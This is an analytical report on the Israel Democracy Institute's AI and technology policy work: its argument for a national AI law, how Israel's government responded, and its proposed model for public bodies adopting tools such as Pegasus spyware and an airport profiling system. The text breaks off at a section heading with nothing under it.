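# The Israel Democracy Institute on AI Regulation and Democracy

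## The institute and its technology programme

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is a private think tank in Jerusalem that researches public policy and tries to persuade the state to act on its findings. Arye Carmon, a historian who had worked in the education ministry, founded it in 1991. Most of its work concerns the courts, elections, the economy and relations between Israel's communities. A smaller programme on technology has proposed a national law on artificial intelligence, guidance for public bodies that adopt new technology, and rules for online platforms and election campaigns.

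IDI is a registered non-profit association, so it cannot issue regulations, compel a ministry to answer a letter or vote on bills in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. It can only try to persuade the people who hold those powers, and it is often hard to establish whether it has succeeded.

### Leadership and money

Yohanan Plesner, a former Knesset member for the centrist party Kadima, has been IDI's president since 2014. Under Plesner, IDI nearly doubled its annual budget and expanded the department that deals with government, according to a profile by AIFL, a US-Israel friendship organisation. Amir Elstein chairs the board, and Suzie Navot, a law professor, is vice president for research. The institute's researchers work in five centres. In 2009 IDI received the Israel Prize, the state's highest honour, for lifetime achievement.

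The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) had a 2025 budget of $13.4 million, according to unaudited figures in its *Annual Report*. Just over half of its income was grants it could spend as it chose, and most of the rest was grants for particular projects. IDI spent more on outreach than on the whole centre that houses the technology programme and also does its constitutional work. Government relations took $1.2 million and communications, media and international strategy took $1.1 million, compared with $1.9 million for the centre.

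Most of the institute's funding is American. The annual report lists three founders: Carmon, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, and Bernard Marcus, a co-founder of the retail chain Home Depot, who died in 2024. The Marcus Foundation still heads the donor list, followed by other family foundations, mostly American, and a few institutional partners, including Israel's energy and environment ministries. No AI developer or online platform appears on the list, which matters because the institute proposes rules for both. However, four donors are anonymous, and two large donors, Irwin Jacobs and Andrew Viterbi, co-founded the chip company Qualcomm.

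### Nonpartisan, or the left's answer to Kohelet?

The Israel Democracy Institute describes itself as an independent, non-partisan "think-and-do tank" and, on its Hebrew *President* page, as non-political. Israeli commentators commonly describe it as the left-leaning counterweight to the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative and libertarian think tank that Moshe Koppel and others founded in Jerusalem in 2012.

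The judicial reform of 2023 sharpened that contrast. Benjamin Netanyahu's new government wanted to give politicians more say in choosing judges, put ministries' legal advisers under ministers' control and give the Knesset the final say on legislation. Kohelet had published many of the policy papers behind the plan, and the government consulted it while preparing the bills, as JNS reported in *NGOs playing an oversized role in the battle*. IDI began campaigning publicly against the plan in November 2022 and kept up its opposition, including in *A Review of the Main Steps to Weaken Democracy in Israel* (Thon Ashkenazy and Benvenisty, 2026), which surveys the government's measures during 2025.

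The contrast between IDI and Kohelet is oversimplified, though. In Israel Hayom's *I visited the most vilified think tank in Israel* (2023), a columnist found that the head of Kohelet's economic forum opposed the reform in its existing form. IDI's largest donor is a foundation many people would call conservative.

That last point comes from one of IDI's harshest critics, Haim Ramon, who calls the institute extremist and partisan in *How the Israel Democracy Institute abandoned both Israel and democracy*. Ramon is a former Labor minister, so this is not simply the right attacking the left. Much of the article is invective, but it makes a specific charge of inconsistency. Ramon writes that before the 2022 election, IDI expected the centre-left to win and proposed making it harder for the Knesset to bring down a government. After Netanyahu won, he says, it dropped the idea and argued for a stronger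 Knesset. He also complains that an IDI conference on threats to democracy had some forty speakers and not one conservative. He puts foreign donations at more than 56 million shekels in 2024, nearly 85% of income, yet he thinks IDI moved left in spite of its funders. None of his examples concerns technology, and they are much more relevant to how a right-wing minister might receive an IDI proposal than to the proposal's merits.

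In its annual report, IDI responds in general terms that it defends limits on power whoever holds it. Plesner and Elstein write there that too much power in any one branch "threatens the rights of all Israelis regardless of their political persuasion". This position is coherent, but it does not address the alleged reversal of 2022.

There is little evidence on whether IDI lost access to the governing coalition because of the campaign. In May 2023, in the middle of the dispute, the programme for IDI's main economic conference, *The Eli Hurvitz Conference on Economy & Society 2023*, still listed the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, to give opening remarks. The programme for the same event three years later (Israel Democracy Institute, 2026) lists several opposition leaders, including Yair Lapid and Benny Gantz, but no serving minister. An election was due that October, which could explain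 the ministers' absence as well as a quarrel would. The 2026 programme also lists many senior officials, including Erez Askal, who heads the national AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office and was on a panel with the head of IDI's technology programme. If relations with ministers did cool, IDI seems to have kept working contact with the civil service.

### The Democracy in the Digital Age Program

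The page *Democracy in the Digital Age Program* groups the subjects of IDI's technology programme into four "revolutions": artificial intelligence, information and social media, surveillance, and cyber. The programme has followed the news closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its researchers wrote about the government's use of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to trace infected people through their phone data. They later wrote about police spyware and facial recognition. The programme added AI to these older interests, and much of its thinking about AI comes from them and concerns who holds data about citizens, what the state may do with that data, and who oversees its use.

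Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler runs the programme. She has a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and did postdoctoral work at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. Her background is in media and privacy law. According to the institute's biography of her, she drew up the code of journalistic ethics for Kan, the public broadcaster, and in 2018 and 2019 she led a team from government, industry, universities and civil society that drafted a new privacy law. Since 2023 she has overseen the ethics tribunal of the Journalists' Association. She also writes monthly for the business magazine TheMarker. Her Hebrew-language book on regulating AI came out in July 2023.

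The programme's page lists only two people besides Shwartz Altshuler: Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz, a senior researcher whose doctorate compared cybersecurity regulation in the United States and England, and Zohar Gofen, a research assistant. Amir Cahane and Gadi Perl, who have co-written work on technology policy with Shwartz Altshuler, are not listed. In 2025 the programme finished a proposal for regulating social media platforms, studied how employers use AI to manage workers, and examined the risks of AI for children, older people, Arab citizens and the ultra-Orthodox. It also gave legal opinions on a broadcasting bill and mapped threats to the 2026 election.

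### Separate work on AI and jobs

IDI's economists also study AI, in a different centre and with different aims. In *Israel Needs Less AI Forecasts and More AI Readiness* (2026), Gilad Be'ery, head of IDI's Economic Reform Program, argues that Israel should focus less on predicting job losses and more on preparing workers and firms. He relies on a June 2025 survey by the Central Bureau of Statistics, the state's statistical agency, which sampled about 1,500 of some 34,700 businesses with ten or more workers, as IDI explains in a Hebrew appendix on survey methods (2025). In the survey, 28% of businesses had used AI in the previous six months, with about 41% in the Tel Aviv district and about 4% in the Jerusalem district. Among the users, weighted by number of employees, 60% had given AI some tasks that people used to do, but only 9% reported any effect on headcount (about 5% had hired fewer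 people and about 4% had cut staff). Be'ery therefore recommends more job training, changes to education and subsidised advice for small and traditional firms. He compares Israel's 28% with about 20% for the European Union, but the EU figure is an estimate. In the longer *Business Adoption of AI in Israel*, IDI explains that it applied Germany's growth rate to older EU data, and warns readers to treat such estimates with caution. The finding that AI has had little effect on headcount may also be becoming outdated. When the bureau repeated the survey in March 2026, firms that had used AI for longer more often reported staff reductions, according to JNS's *Israel sees sharp rise in workplace AI use across sectors*.

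### How a think tank reaches the government

Israeli ministries often publish drafts of new policies and bills for public comment. Detailed comments from lawyers can give officials arguments or wording that they lack the time to work out themselves. IDI's 2022 opinion on AI policy was one such comment. These comments reach officials before ministers have committed themselves, but officials are free to ignore them.

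Once a government bill reaches the Knesset, a committee goes through it between votes and hears from outside experts, which gives researchers a chance to get particular clauses changed. IDI counts 163 appearances before Knesset committees in 2025, across all its subjects. These hearings are of little use to a think tank that wants a new law, because usually there is no bill to discuss.

Researchers can also draft legislation themselves, as Shwartz Altshuler's team did with the privacy law. A finished draft is harder to dismiss as vague, but it still needs a minister or Knesset member to sponsor it. A checklist or manual, such as IDI's 2024 guide for public bodies, can go straight to officials, who can start using it without waiting for legislation.

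The press is IDI's most visible route to influence. The institute reports 382 television and radio interviews in 2025, and its *AI & Tech* page includes many opinion articles and podcasts alongside longer research. Press work can bring a subject to a minister's attention, but it rarely determines what the minister then does.

IDI reports that in 2025 it won 11 government tenders and other competitive bids and held 668 meetings with politicians, officials and leaders of civil society groups, and that the statistics bureau appointed IDI experts to some of its professional committees. All these figures measure IDI's effort rather than its influence on policy.

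### Documented influence

Documented influence means a state decision that an official source, or a source independent of IDI, traces to IDI's work. A ministry paper that credits an IDI opinion for a change or a court ruling that relies on IDI research would qualify. A government measure that merely resembles an earlier IDI recommendation would not, because IDI and the government may both have copied the European Union, or officials may have had the idea first.

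IDI writes on the technology programme's page that its research "has played a role in safeguarding critical information systems" for government and business, and that it contributed to cyber regulation in Israel. These claims may well be true, but readers cannot check them because IDI does not name the systems, the regulations or any official who used the research.

Other claims are easier to test. IDI reports that the High Court of Justice cited its research three times in a September 2025 ruling on how the state should appoint its Civil Service Commissioner. The judgment is public, so readers can check how the judges used the research. IDI's influence on a bill about complaints against the police is harder to establish. By its account, its researchers lobbied and the bill then changed considerably before its first vote, but that sequence does not show who caused the changes.

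Even IDI's role in the AI survey is unclear. IDI lists its part in launching the survey among its achievements for 2025, and the claim that the bureau consulted it comes from IDI itself. IDI says the bureau also consulted the Bank of Israel and the Israel Innovation Authority. Confirmation from the bureau would show that IDI helped, but not which questions it shaped.

The test is strict and will miss some real influence. An official who picks up an idea in a private meeting seldom records where it came from, and a right-wing minister may have good reason not to credit IDI in public. IDI may therefore have had influence that nobody has documented.

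## The argument for a national AI law

In August 2021, Israel's government put its innovation minister in charge of AI policy through Government Decision 212. The minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, published a draft for public comment on 30 October 2022, two days before a general election. It was the first time an Israeli government had consulted the public on principles for AI. In a 17-page reply on 24 December, IDI praised the work behind the draft but rejected its main recommendation.

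That recommendation was not to pass a horizontal law (one law covering AI in every sector) "at this stage". Farkash-Hacohen preferred sectoral regulation, in which each existing regulator decides whether its field, such as banking or health, needs AI rules. Regulators would favour soft regulation: ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. They would also run regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. The draft listed six ethical principles adapted from those of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Farkash-Hacohen did not rule out a law once the technology had matured, so the dispute with IDI was partly about timing.

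### IDI's case for binding rules

Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane and Perl signed the opinion with Ori Freiman, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada. They first argue that a company will usually follow a principle such as reliability, because unreliable products sell badly. But a credit-rating company with an opaque model has much less commercial reason to check whether the model discriminates between customers on forbidden grounds. The Israel Democracy Institute therefore expects voluntary rules to fail where they conflict with profit, and warns of "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty debate about ethics to delay effective regulation.

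The opinion's main example is facial recognition. In 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or suspended sales of the technology to police, but Clearview AI, a smaller company whose business depended on it, did not. The opinion cites a BuzzFeed News investigation that found police in at least 24 countries had used Clearview's product. BuzzFeed's records ended in February 2020, before the big companies made their pledges, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Clearview did keep selling after the pledges, however, so the point about incentives still holds.

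IDI also argues for red lines, which are uses of AI that the law forbids outright. It says a use may warrant a ban because it violates rights too seriously, or because the technology is too immature to trust, in which case the ban could be temporary. The opinion counts software meant to detect emotions among the immature technologies, citing a warning from Britain's information commissioner. IDI argues that principles such as "equality" or "humans at the centre" cannot settle which uses to forbid, and that a state committed to soft rules cannot enforce the bans.

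IDI also argues that sandboxes, one of the government's favourite tools, work poorly without binding rules. A sandbox offers companies relief from rules, so a company that faces no binding rules has little to gain by joining one. This argument is good for AI-specific duties but weaker in fields such as banking and medicine, where companies already need permission for much of what they do.

### Israel as a "backyard"

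IDI argues that Israel could become a "backyard" where companies develop and test systems that other countries forbid. It cites a 2022 study by Elad Yom-Tov and Yishai Ofran, who found that clinical trials moved towards countries with weaker data protection after the European Union and California tightened their privacy laws. The study found an association, so the shift may have had other causes, and clinical trials differ from software development. The opinion's footnotes include Israeli examples. Israeli companies became leaders in offensive spyware, and an industry in Israel sold binary options, a high-risk financial bet, to investors abroad until the Knesset made it a crime.

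IDI reasons that a gap between Israeli and foreign AI standards would mostly hurt Israelis subject to systems built for the local market, because exporters will have to meet foreign standards anyway. A similar problem had just come up in privacy law. In 2022 officials considered giving personal data from Europe stronger protection than Israelis' own data, to preserve Israel's standing under EU privacy rules. IDI's opinion calls this close to absurd. IDI does not, however, think Israel must copy foreign law word for word.

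### The public sector and the choice of ministry

The draft dealt only with private companies. IDI objected that public bodies already use AI to allocate benefits, collect tax and enforce the law, and that the two sectors affect each other. Government tenders influence what companies build, and products designed for companies end up in public offices. IDI warned that leaving the state out would create duplicate and contradictory rules later.

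IDI also wanted the Justice Ministry to take over the legislation, because the Innovation Ministry exists to promote industry. The draft listed growth and Israeli leadership in innovation first among its ethical principles, which supports IDI's objection. However, the Justice Ministry's economic law department had helped write the draft, so putting that ministry in charge might not have changed the policy.

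IDI also objected that the draft treated AI in a "bubble", apart from privacy, cyber security, competition and election law. It argued that Israel could not regulate AI well while its privacy and cyber laws remained neglected. It wanted regulators to examine each stage of a system's development, from collecting data to installing the finished product. For example, it asked whether Israel should allow a system trained on data from China's social-scoring schemes, and compared this to an Israeli criminal trial using intelligence that a foreign state obtained by torture.

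### What IDI asked for

The Israel Democracy Institute recommended combining horizontal and sectoral regulation. A horizontal law could require all government AI systems to be registered, make operators disclose that a chatbot is a machine, and ban certain uses in every sector. Sectoral rules could deal with particular problems, as New York City does by requiring independent bias audits of hiring software. IDI objected that sectoral rules alone could conflict, miss systems outside every regulator's field, and leave some regulators with less technical knowledge than others. Soft regulation would be a temporary measure while the state drafted the law.

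IDI asked Israel to adopt at least the bans in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. It singled out the bans on social scoring by public authorities and on live biometric identification for law enforcement. The only exceptions would be for national security, and security agencies would have to use the systems proportionately and according to need.

The proposal was stricter on the police than the EU draft, which allowed live identification in some cases, such as a search for a missing child. IDI was cautious because Israeli law already exempts security agencies from much of its privacy regime, and because the Shin Bet had used counter-terrorism tools for civilian contact tracing during the pandemic. IDI feared that a broad security exemption would let forbidden systems spread from the security services to civilian use.

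Even without a horizontal law, IDI wanted the state to start updating copyright law, the Protection of Privacy Law, the Evidence Ordinance and government procurement legislation. The Justice Ministry would run the process on a fixed timetable. This was probably the most practical part of the opinion, because a minister could accept it without agreeing that Israel needed a horizontal law.

### A risk test and a regulator

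The opinion gave little guidance on how to judge which systems are dangerous, or who should do it. Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler (2023) address both questions in *Human, Machine, State*. They propose a two-step test in which an assessor first considers how dangerous the system is as designed, and then how well its task matches its outcome, meaning how likely it is to cause harm outside the role its designers intended.

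A bank, for example, may want software to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. The software can do serious damage even when used exactly as intended. Someone wrongly refused may lose a home and never learn the reason, and a postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity or income. The assessor would rate the danger as high before considering any misuse.

At the second step, the assessor looks for gaps between the software's purpose, predicting repayment, and how it will work in practice. If the bank trained the software on past loans, the data covers only people the bank approved, so the software may misjudge groups the bank rarely served. An employer might also buy the scores and treat them as a measure of character. The bank could respond by testing the software on those groups and forbidding any use of the scores outside lending.

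This second step is most useful for systems that look harmless. A tool that picks which customers receive loan advertisements would probably pass the first step, but the bank could later use its output to set interest rates. IDI's test gives more weight to such changes in use than the EU's law, which classifies systems largely by their intended purpose. IDI's test is also harder to apply, because nobody can foresee every later use and an assessor would have to repeat the test when the use changed.

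Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler suggest making the regulator a unit inside the Regulatory Authority, the government body that reviews regulation across ministries. The arrangement would last for the next few years, until the field stabilises. The state would not have to build a new agency, but the unit would need legal powers to do more than advise. The book repeats the call to update existing statutes and adds competition and consumer protection law to the list.

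### The case for restraint

The government answered that the technology was too young for a general law and that many other countries were also holding back. Farkash-Hacohen described the aim as "responsible innovation", a balance between protecting individuals and keeping Israel's technology industry strong. That industry produces 18% of Israel's GDP and half of its exports, according to a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the same commentary, the government reasoned that a rigid Israeli law might diverge from foreign rules as they developed, and companies would then have to comply with both.

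IDI replied that clear rules encourage investment, and that uncertainty had already shrunk because chatbots and image generators were on the market. The opinion came out less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second point has held up well. But the government's main worry was what a horizontal law would cost small companies, and IDI gave no estimate of that.

The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, took a middle position in a joint response with the Hebrew University's Federmann Center, a cyber research centre also listed among the affiliations of IDI's signatories. The two organisations called the decision against a horizontal law "rational and understandable" and thought such a law would hold back local industry. But they wanted a national regulator with binding powers over sectoral regulators, able to issue them instructions and hear appeals against their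 decisions. They modelled it on the role that a 2018 draft law proposed for Israel's National Cyber Directorate.

Tachlith and Federmann also wanted all regulators to use the same method, developed by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard. A regulator first asks whether existing law covers a new technology, whether applying that law would serve its purpose, and whether the responsible body has the necessary powers and expertise. It then decides whether to permit or restrict the technology while it learns more, and finally whether to extend the old law, write new rules or create a new regime. Tachlith and Federmann would depart from soft regulation where AI has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, or where waiting would make later regulation too difficult. So even respondents who accepted the government's central choice thought its coordination plan was too weak.

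### What the final policy accepted

In December 2023 Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published the final version, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares it with the requests in IDI's opinion and, in the last row, with the book.

| IDI's request | Final policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine a horizontal law with sectoral rules | Sectoral rules only, with periodic review of the need for a horizontal law | Refused |
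| Adopt at least the EU draft's bans | No bans | Refused |
| Give people subject to automated decisions legal rights | Non-binding principles on notice and explanation, "to the extent possible" | Partly met |
| Keep Israeli rules in harmony with those abroad | Consistency with leading countries where possible | Partly met |
| Cover the public sector | Private sector only, with separate work on government use | Refused |
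| Put the Justice Ministry in charge | Innovation Ministry leads, with the Justice Ministry as partner | Refused |
| Amend named statutes to a timetable | No timetable for amending them | Refused |
| Examine risk at every stage of development | Principles for the whole life cycle and a planned risk-management tool | Partly met |
| Create an AI unit in the Regulatory Authority | An advisory centre under the Innovation Ministry, with the Authority on its steering committee | Partly met |

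The government refused every request that would have bound it or the companies. The requests it partly met are poor evidence of IDI's influence, because the October 2022 draft already contained ethical principles on transparency, a commitment to follow foreign practice, and a plan for a risk-management tool. The draft had also proposed a government "knowledge and coordination" centre with much the same job as the new AI Policy Coordination Center, which DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, describes as the main addition after the public comments. The final version mostly filled in the centre's functions and governance. The ministry's English summary thanks no respondent by name and refers only to consultations with civil society organisations in general.

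Political hostility to IDI is a weak explanation for the refusals. Farkash-Hacohen, who belonged to a centrist party, chose soft regulation before Netanyahu returned to power. Ofir Akunis, the Likud minister who approved the final policy, kept that approach.

The means of carrying out the policy were weak at first. IAPP pointed out that the centre could neither make nor enforce decisions, and predicted that contracts with foreign clients would change companies' behaviour more than the policy would. If so, IDI's worry about products made for Israelis still applies, because no foreign client insists on protections for Israelis. Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* reported that the government had not yet allocated funding for the centre and had barely begun to staff it. The Tech Policy Institute accepted soft regulation in the short term but urged Israel to move towards legislation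 as other leading economies did.

### More money and a new directorate

Since then the government has put far more effort into promoting AI than into restricting it. By April 2025 its national programme had a budget of about NIS 1 billion for 2021 to 2026, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The money was for research, computing power, skilled staff, and AI in industry and public services. The programme kept the 2023 approach to regulation.

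On 21 September 2025, the government adopted Decision 3375, which created the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. Its head reports directly to the prime minister, and its planned 2026 budget was NIS 120 million, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective*. The directorate gives Israel the central AI body that several respondents had wanted in 2022, but with a different purpose. When ministers approved its preliminary work plan in 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said the aim was to ensure "Israel's technological superiority", according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*.

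In June 2026 the government approved a national plan to spread AI through the economy and public services, according to *Israel Approves National AI Plan to Strengthen Technological Self-Reliance* (Benson, 2026). Even critics of the plan could want more promotion of AI, as in the complaint in Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* that the directorate had ignored a supercomputer, an independent language model and the electricity shortage. In late 2026 Israel still had no horizontal AI law, and no government bill for one was publicly known.

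Sectoral regulation has moved forward in finance. A government team published its final report on AI in the financial sector in December 2025, and in November 2026 the Israel Securities Authority published a draft directive on AI in investment advice, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande. This is roughly how the 2023 policy was meant to work. But the report came almost two years after the policy, and financial regulators are unusually experienced.

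The state has also been more willing to legislate in the neighbouring fields that IDI called neglected. In August 2024 the Knesset passed a major amendment to the Protection of Privacy Law, which took effect a year later and gave the privacy regulator power to impose much larger fines. In 2023 the government adopted special rules for data from Europe, but since January 2025 these have also protected Israelis' data held in the same databases. In 2026 it published a draft National Cyber Protection Law, which would set mandatory standards for essential organisations in fields such as energy, health and water. This was its third attempt in recent years, according to law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026). These measures address part of IDI's "bubble" complaint, but they do not set red lines for AI. The pressure for privacy reform also long predates the 2022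 opinion.

### Is Europe still the standard to match?

IDI wrote its opinion when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The Act came into force in August 2024, with bans applying from February 2025, rules for general-purpose models from August 2025 and most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. Shwartz Altshuler told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that the law created "a new kind of experiment", because it regulated technology before its effects were known.

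In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. This supports the Israeli government's argument, because if the Knesset had copied the European timetable in 2024, Israeli companies might have faced the duties before their European competitors did. IDI's opinion also cited two US bills, on algorithmic accountability and on federal use of facial recognition, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

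However, the Commission's proposal kept the existing bans, which were the part of the EU law that IDI most clearly asked Israel to adopt. The final Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, a technology IDI had singled out as doubtful. The backyard argument is therefore stronger than it was in 2022 for banned uses, but weaker for the many duties on high-risk systems.

Israel has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a treaty open to countries outside Europe. No state had ratified it when *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was published. Ratification would give the government a new reason to consider legislation, but signing alone gives Israelis no rights they could enforce in court, for example if they were denied a loan by an algorithm.

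## Rules for public bodies that adopt new technology

Israel's 2023 AI policy covered only private companies, although IDI had objected a year earlier that public bodies were already using AI on citizens. IDI's next proposal, *A Guide for the Adoption of New Technologies by Local Government* (Shwartz Altshuler and Perl, 2024), did not need a new law. It proposes checks that a ministry, a city or the police could run before and after buying any new technology, not just AI. The English title is too narrow, because the Hebrew one refers to government authorities in general and both of the guide's Israeli examples concern the national police.

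### Three failures

The school district in Houston, Texas, began rating its teachers in 2010. One of its three criteria was how much pupils' test results improved, and between 2011 and 2015 the district bought software from the company SAS to measure this. Raw improvement is a poor measure of teaching, because a class that already does well has little room to improve, and a class in a deprived area may struggle even with an excellent teacher. SAS's software therefore compared each teacher with similar teachers in the district and then sorted them into quality bands, but SAS kept the exact method a trade secret.

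The district had previously used such ratings to inform policy, not to judge individual teachers. It then announced that it would reconsider the jobs of the lowest-rated 15%, and the teachers' union said the district dismissed people on their scores alone. In 2017 a federal court accepted that teachers who could not check a score could not properly contest a dismissal, but the court also held that the US constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Shwartz Altshuler and Perl read the judgment to mean that an inaccurate system might have been acceptable if the district had been able to explain its scores.

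The second failure is the Israel Police's use of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO. Pegasus gives its operator remote access to almost everything on a phone, including messages, photos, the microphone and the camera. In January 2022 the newspaper Calcalist reported that police had used it on Israeli citizens without court orders. Police at first denied using it. The attorney general then froze its use and appointed a team under Deputy Attorney General Amit Merari to investigate.

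Merari's team found no sign that police had infected phones without a court order, so it did not support Calcalist's most serious allegation. However, the orders only allowed police to intercept live communications, and the system also copied material already stored on the phone, such as contacts, calendars and notes. Police lawyers had asked for those functions to be disabled, but nobody did this, and police used the system with them from about the start of 2016. The team checked a sample of cases and thought the extra material had stayed with intelligence staff. It later emerged that investigators might have used some of it, and prosecutors dropped charges as a result. A police lawyer told a Knesset committee in 2023 that police had tried to infect phones more than 1,000 times.

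The third failure came to light in a drugs case. An AI system flagged an Israeli citizen as a possible smuggler when he landed at Ben Gurion Airport, and police searched his bags and found ketamine. Officers testified that they had followed the system's instructions without using their own judgement and did not know how it worked. A police lawyer, however, told the Knesset that officers kept their discretion. The defendant suspected that the system had flagged him using forbidden criteria such as sexual orientation. The state denied using any unlawful criterion but disclosed only that the system used demographic data and records of past drug seizures.

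In September 2022 a court ordered the police to tell the defence how the system worked, and the prosecution cancelled the indictment. A year later the Supreme Court accepted the state's appeal, after the police had explained the system to the judges without the defence present. The judges had asked about proxy bias, in which permitted data stands in for forbidden data. Shwartz Altshuler and Perl give the example of a system that selects people from Qalansawe, an Arab town, and therefore selects Arabs even if it has no data on who is Arab.

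### The Dutch success

The guide's example of success is face recognition in the Netherlands. Dutch police began using it in 2016 to look for suspects in recorded footage from security cameras and officers' body cameras. Their rules did not allow live identification of people in public places, and the responsible minister said publicly that live use did not suit the values of Dutch society. A match could serve as evidence only if two experts had separately confirmed it. The Dutch privacy regulator gave its views, and outside experts and academics spoke at a public hearing.

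Shwartz Altshuler and Perl count this as a procedural success because the police set limits in advance, consulted other bodies and were open about what they were doing. They give no figures on how many crimes the system solved or how many people it misidentified, and their source for the main safeguards is a master's thesis.

The paper also reports that Dutch border police built databases of photographs of tourists and asylum seekers who were not suspected of anything, and that there were attempts to get permission for live identification. Yet it concludes, too generously, that the Netherlands avoided every failing it found elsewhere. The Dutch case does show that a police force can discuss a sensitive tool in public and go on using it, which the Israel Police said it could not do.

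### Did officials mistake new powers for upgrades?

Shwartz Altshuler and Perl find that officials in Houston and in both Israeli cases did not consult widely before using the tool, write proper procedures for it, or check afterwards whether it worked. They find no corruption or deliberate abuse. They think officials skipped the usual checks because they mistook a disruptive technology for an ordinary upgrade.

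The term "disruptive" comes from business research, where it describes inventions that undermine an existing market. IDI uses it for a tool that gives a public body a new power or shifts the balance of power between state and citizen. Such a tool can be cheap and technically unremarkable. Police bought Pegasus to keep up with suspects who had moved from ordinary phone calls to internet calls. They treated it as a better wiretap, but it gave the police access to a person's whole digital life for the first time. Similarly, Houston saw its software as one more measure of teaching, and the Israel Police saw the airport system as a quicker way to choose whom to search.

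The guide considers other explanations, including a lack of experts, outdated laws and the power of technology companies. It accepts that each may have contributed, but points out that the same failings appeared in different countries and with different technologies, and that some of the bodies involved knew how to write procedures. Ignorance is an especially weak explanation in the airport case, because the police did much of the development themselves.

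The Pegasus evidence only partly fits the diagnosis. Merari's team concluded that senior officers had not grasped how big a change the system brought. But the police's lawyers had recognised that some functions went beyond the law and asked for their removal, and the organisation failed to act. A questionnaire that helps officials recognise a disruptive tool would not have fixed that failure, though a check before deployment might have.

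Secrecy also explains a lot. Merari's team found no document showing that the police had told the Justice Ministry what the system could do beyond its legal limits, and the ministry's lawyers could not object to functions they did not know about. The airport system also stayed hidden from the Knesset and the public for years. Secrecy explains less about Houston, where the district rated teachers openly and only the formula was secret.

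Gaps in the law matter less than one might expect. Parliament had not foreseen a single tool that could both intercept calls and search stored data, but Israeli law already required a different kind of order for each, from different judges, and the police exceeded those limits. Weak courts prolonged problems but did not cause them. A judge hears about a system only after it has harmed someone who can sue or who faces trial, and then rules on that case alone. In the airport case, the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the defence was entitled to the information, not whether the system was lawful.

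The upgrade theory is plausible, but four cases cannot establish it. The cases selected were three known failures and one success. The Dutch police differed from the others in their view of the technology, but also in having an active privacy regulator and a minister willing to set limits in public.

### The three-stage model

The model starts when a public body decides to buy a tool. The unit that wants it fills in a "risk and disruption" questionnaire with the procurement staff. They state whether the tool gives the body a power it lacked, whether it changes who makes decisions, and which rights it could affect. They also consider whether the body could explain a decision to the public or in a sworn statement to a court, whether some groups would be more exposed than others, and what other democracies have learned from similar tools. They attach a review of the research.

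The body's own legal advisers read the answers and decide whether there is cause for concern. If there is, the body must convene an impact assessment forum. An impact assessment systematically examines whom a system may harm, and how, before the system is used. The forum brings together outside technical experts, lawyers from the body and the Justice Ministry, and officials from the privacy, innovation and cyber authorities. It can only advise, but the body must answer its comments in writing, give reasons for rejecting any of them, and write operating procedures that become part of the purchase documents.

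The next checks come after the purchase but before wide use, usually in a pilot. Staff check that users have procedures and training, that the tool performs as promised, that its results meet the legal requirements, and that someone will repair faults. An interministerial team then updates the risk assessment, and the director general has to sign before the tool goes into general use, so that one senior person is responsible.

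The last stage is a review about a year later, or on another date set during the second stage. Reviewers look for faults, unapproved uses, and software that was meant to advise on decisions but now in effect makes them.

Shwartz Altshuler and Perl borrow from Canada, where the government must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it adopts an automated decision system. The assessment uses a questionnaire to place each system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. They mainly criticize the assessment for covering only AI and for taking place only once. They also draw on the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly those on risk management, documentation and transparency.

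### The airport system under the model

An honest answer to the questionnaire would have flagged the airport system as a concern. The system changed who chose the people to search, it could expose some groups more than others, and police could not or would not explain its choices in court. The forum could then have asked about proxies such as home town. But the police's own lawyers would have decided whether to convene the forum, and they might have seen no need if they believed that officers kept their discretion. The Justice Ministry gets a copy of every questionnaire, which is some protection, but its approval is not required. A process that begins with a purchase could also miss a tool that police had largely built themselves.

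The pilot would probably have done the most good. Anyone watching officers, or asking about their training, could have noticed that they treated recommendations as orders. The system's accuracy would have been harder to judge. It learned partly from past seizures, and those records cover only people police had chosen to search. A fair test needs a comparison, for example with passengers picked at random, and the guide does not call for one. Without it, police could have found plenty of drugs in the pilot and still not known whether the system was better or fairer than an experienced officer.

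The later review could have caught problems that take time to develop. If the system sends officers to search more people from one town, they will find more drugs on people from that town, and the new data will seem to justify the extra searches. Reviewers could spot this only if police had also recorded the searches that found nothing. The authors admit that this stage is less structured than the others, because keeping an AI system reliable over time is an unsolved research problem.

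None of the three stages would have given the defendant the system's criteria. The completed forms go to lawyers, officials and the director general, and the model does not require anyone to publish them. This omission is surprising in a guide that attributes so many problems to a lack of transparency. Still, the judges could have asked to see test results. In the actual case, the state argued that a system that only makes recommendations did not need the validation required of one that makes decisions.

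### Delay, cost and secrecy

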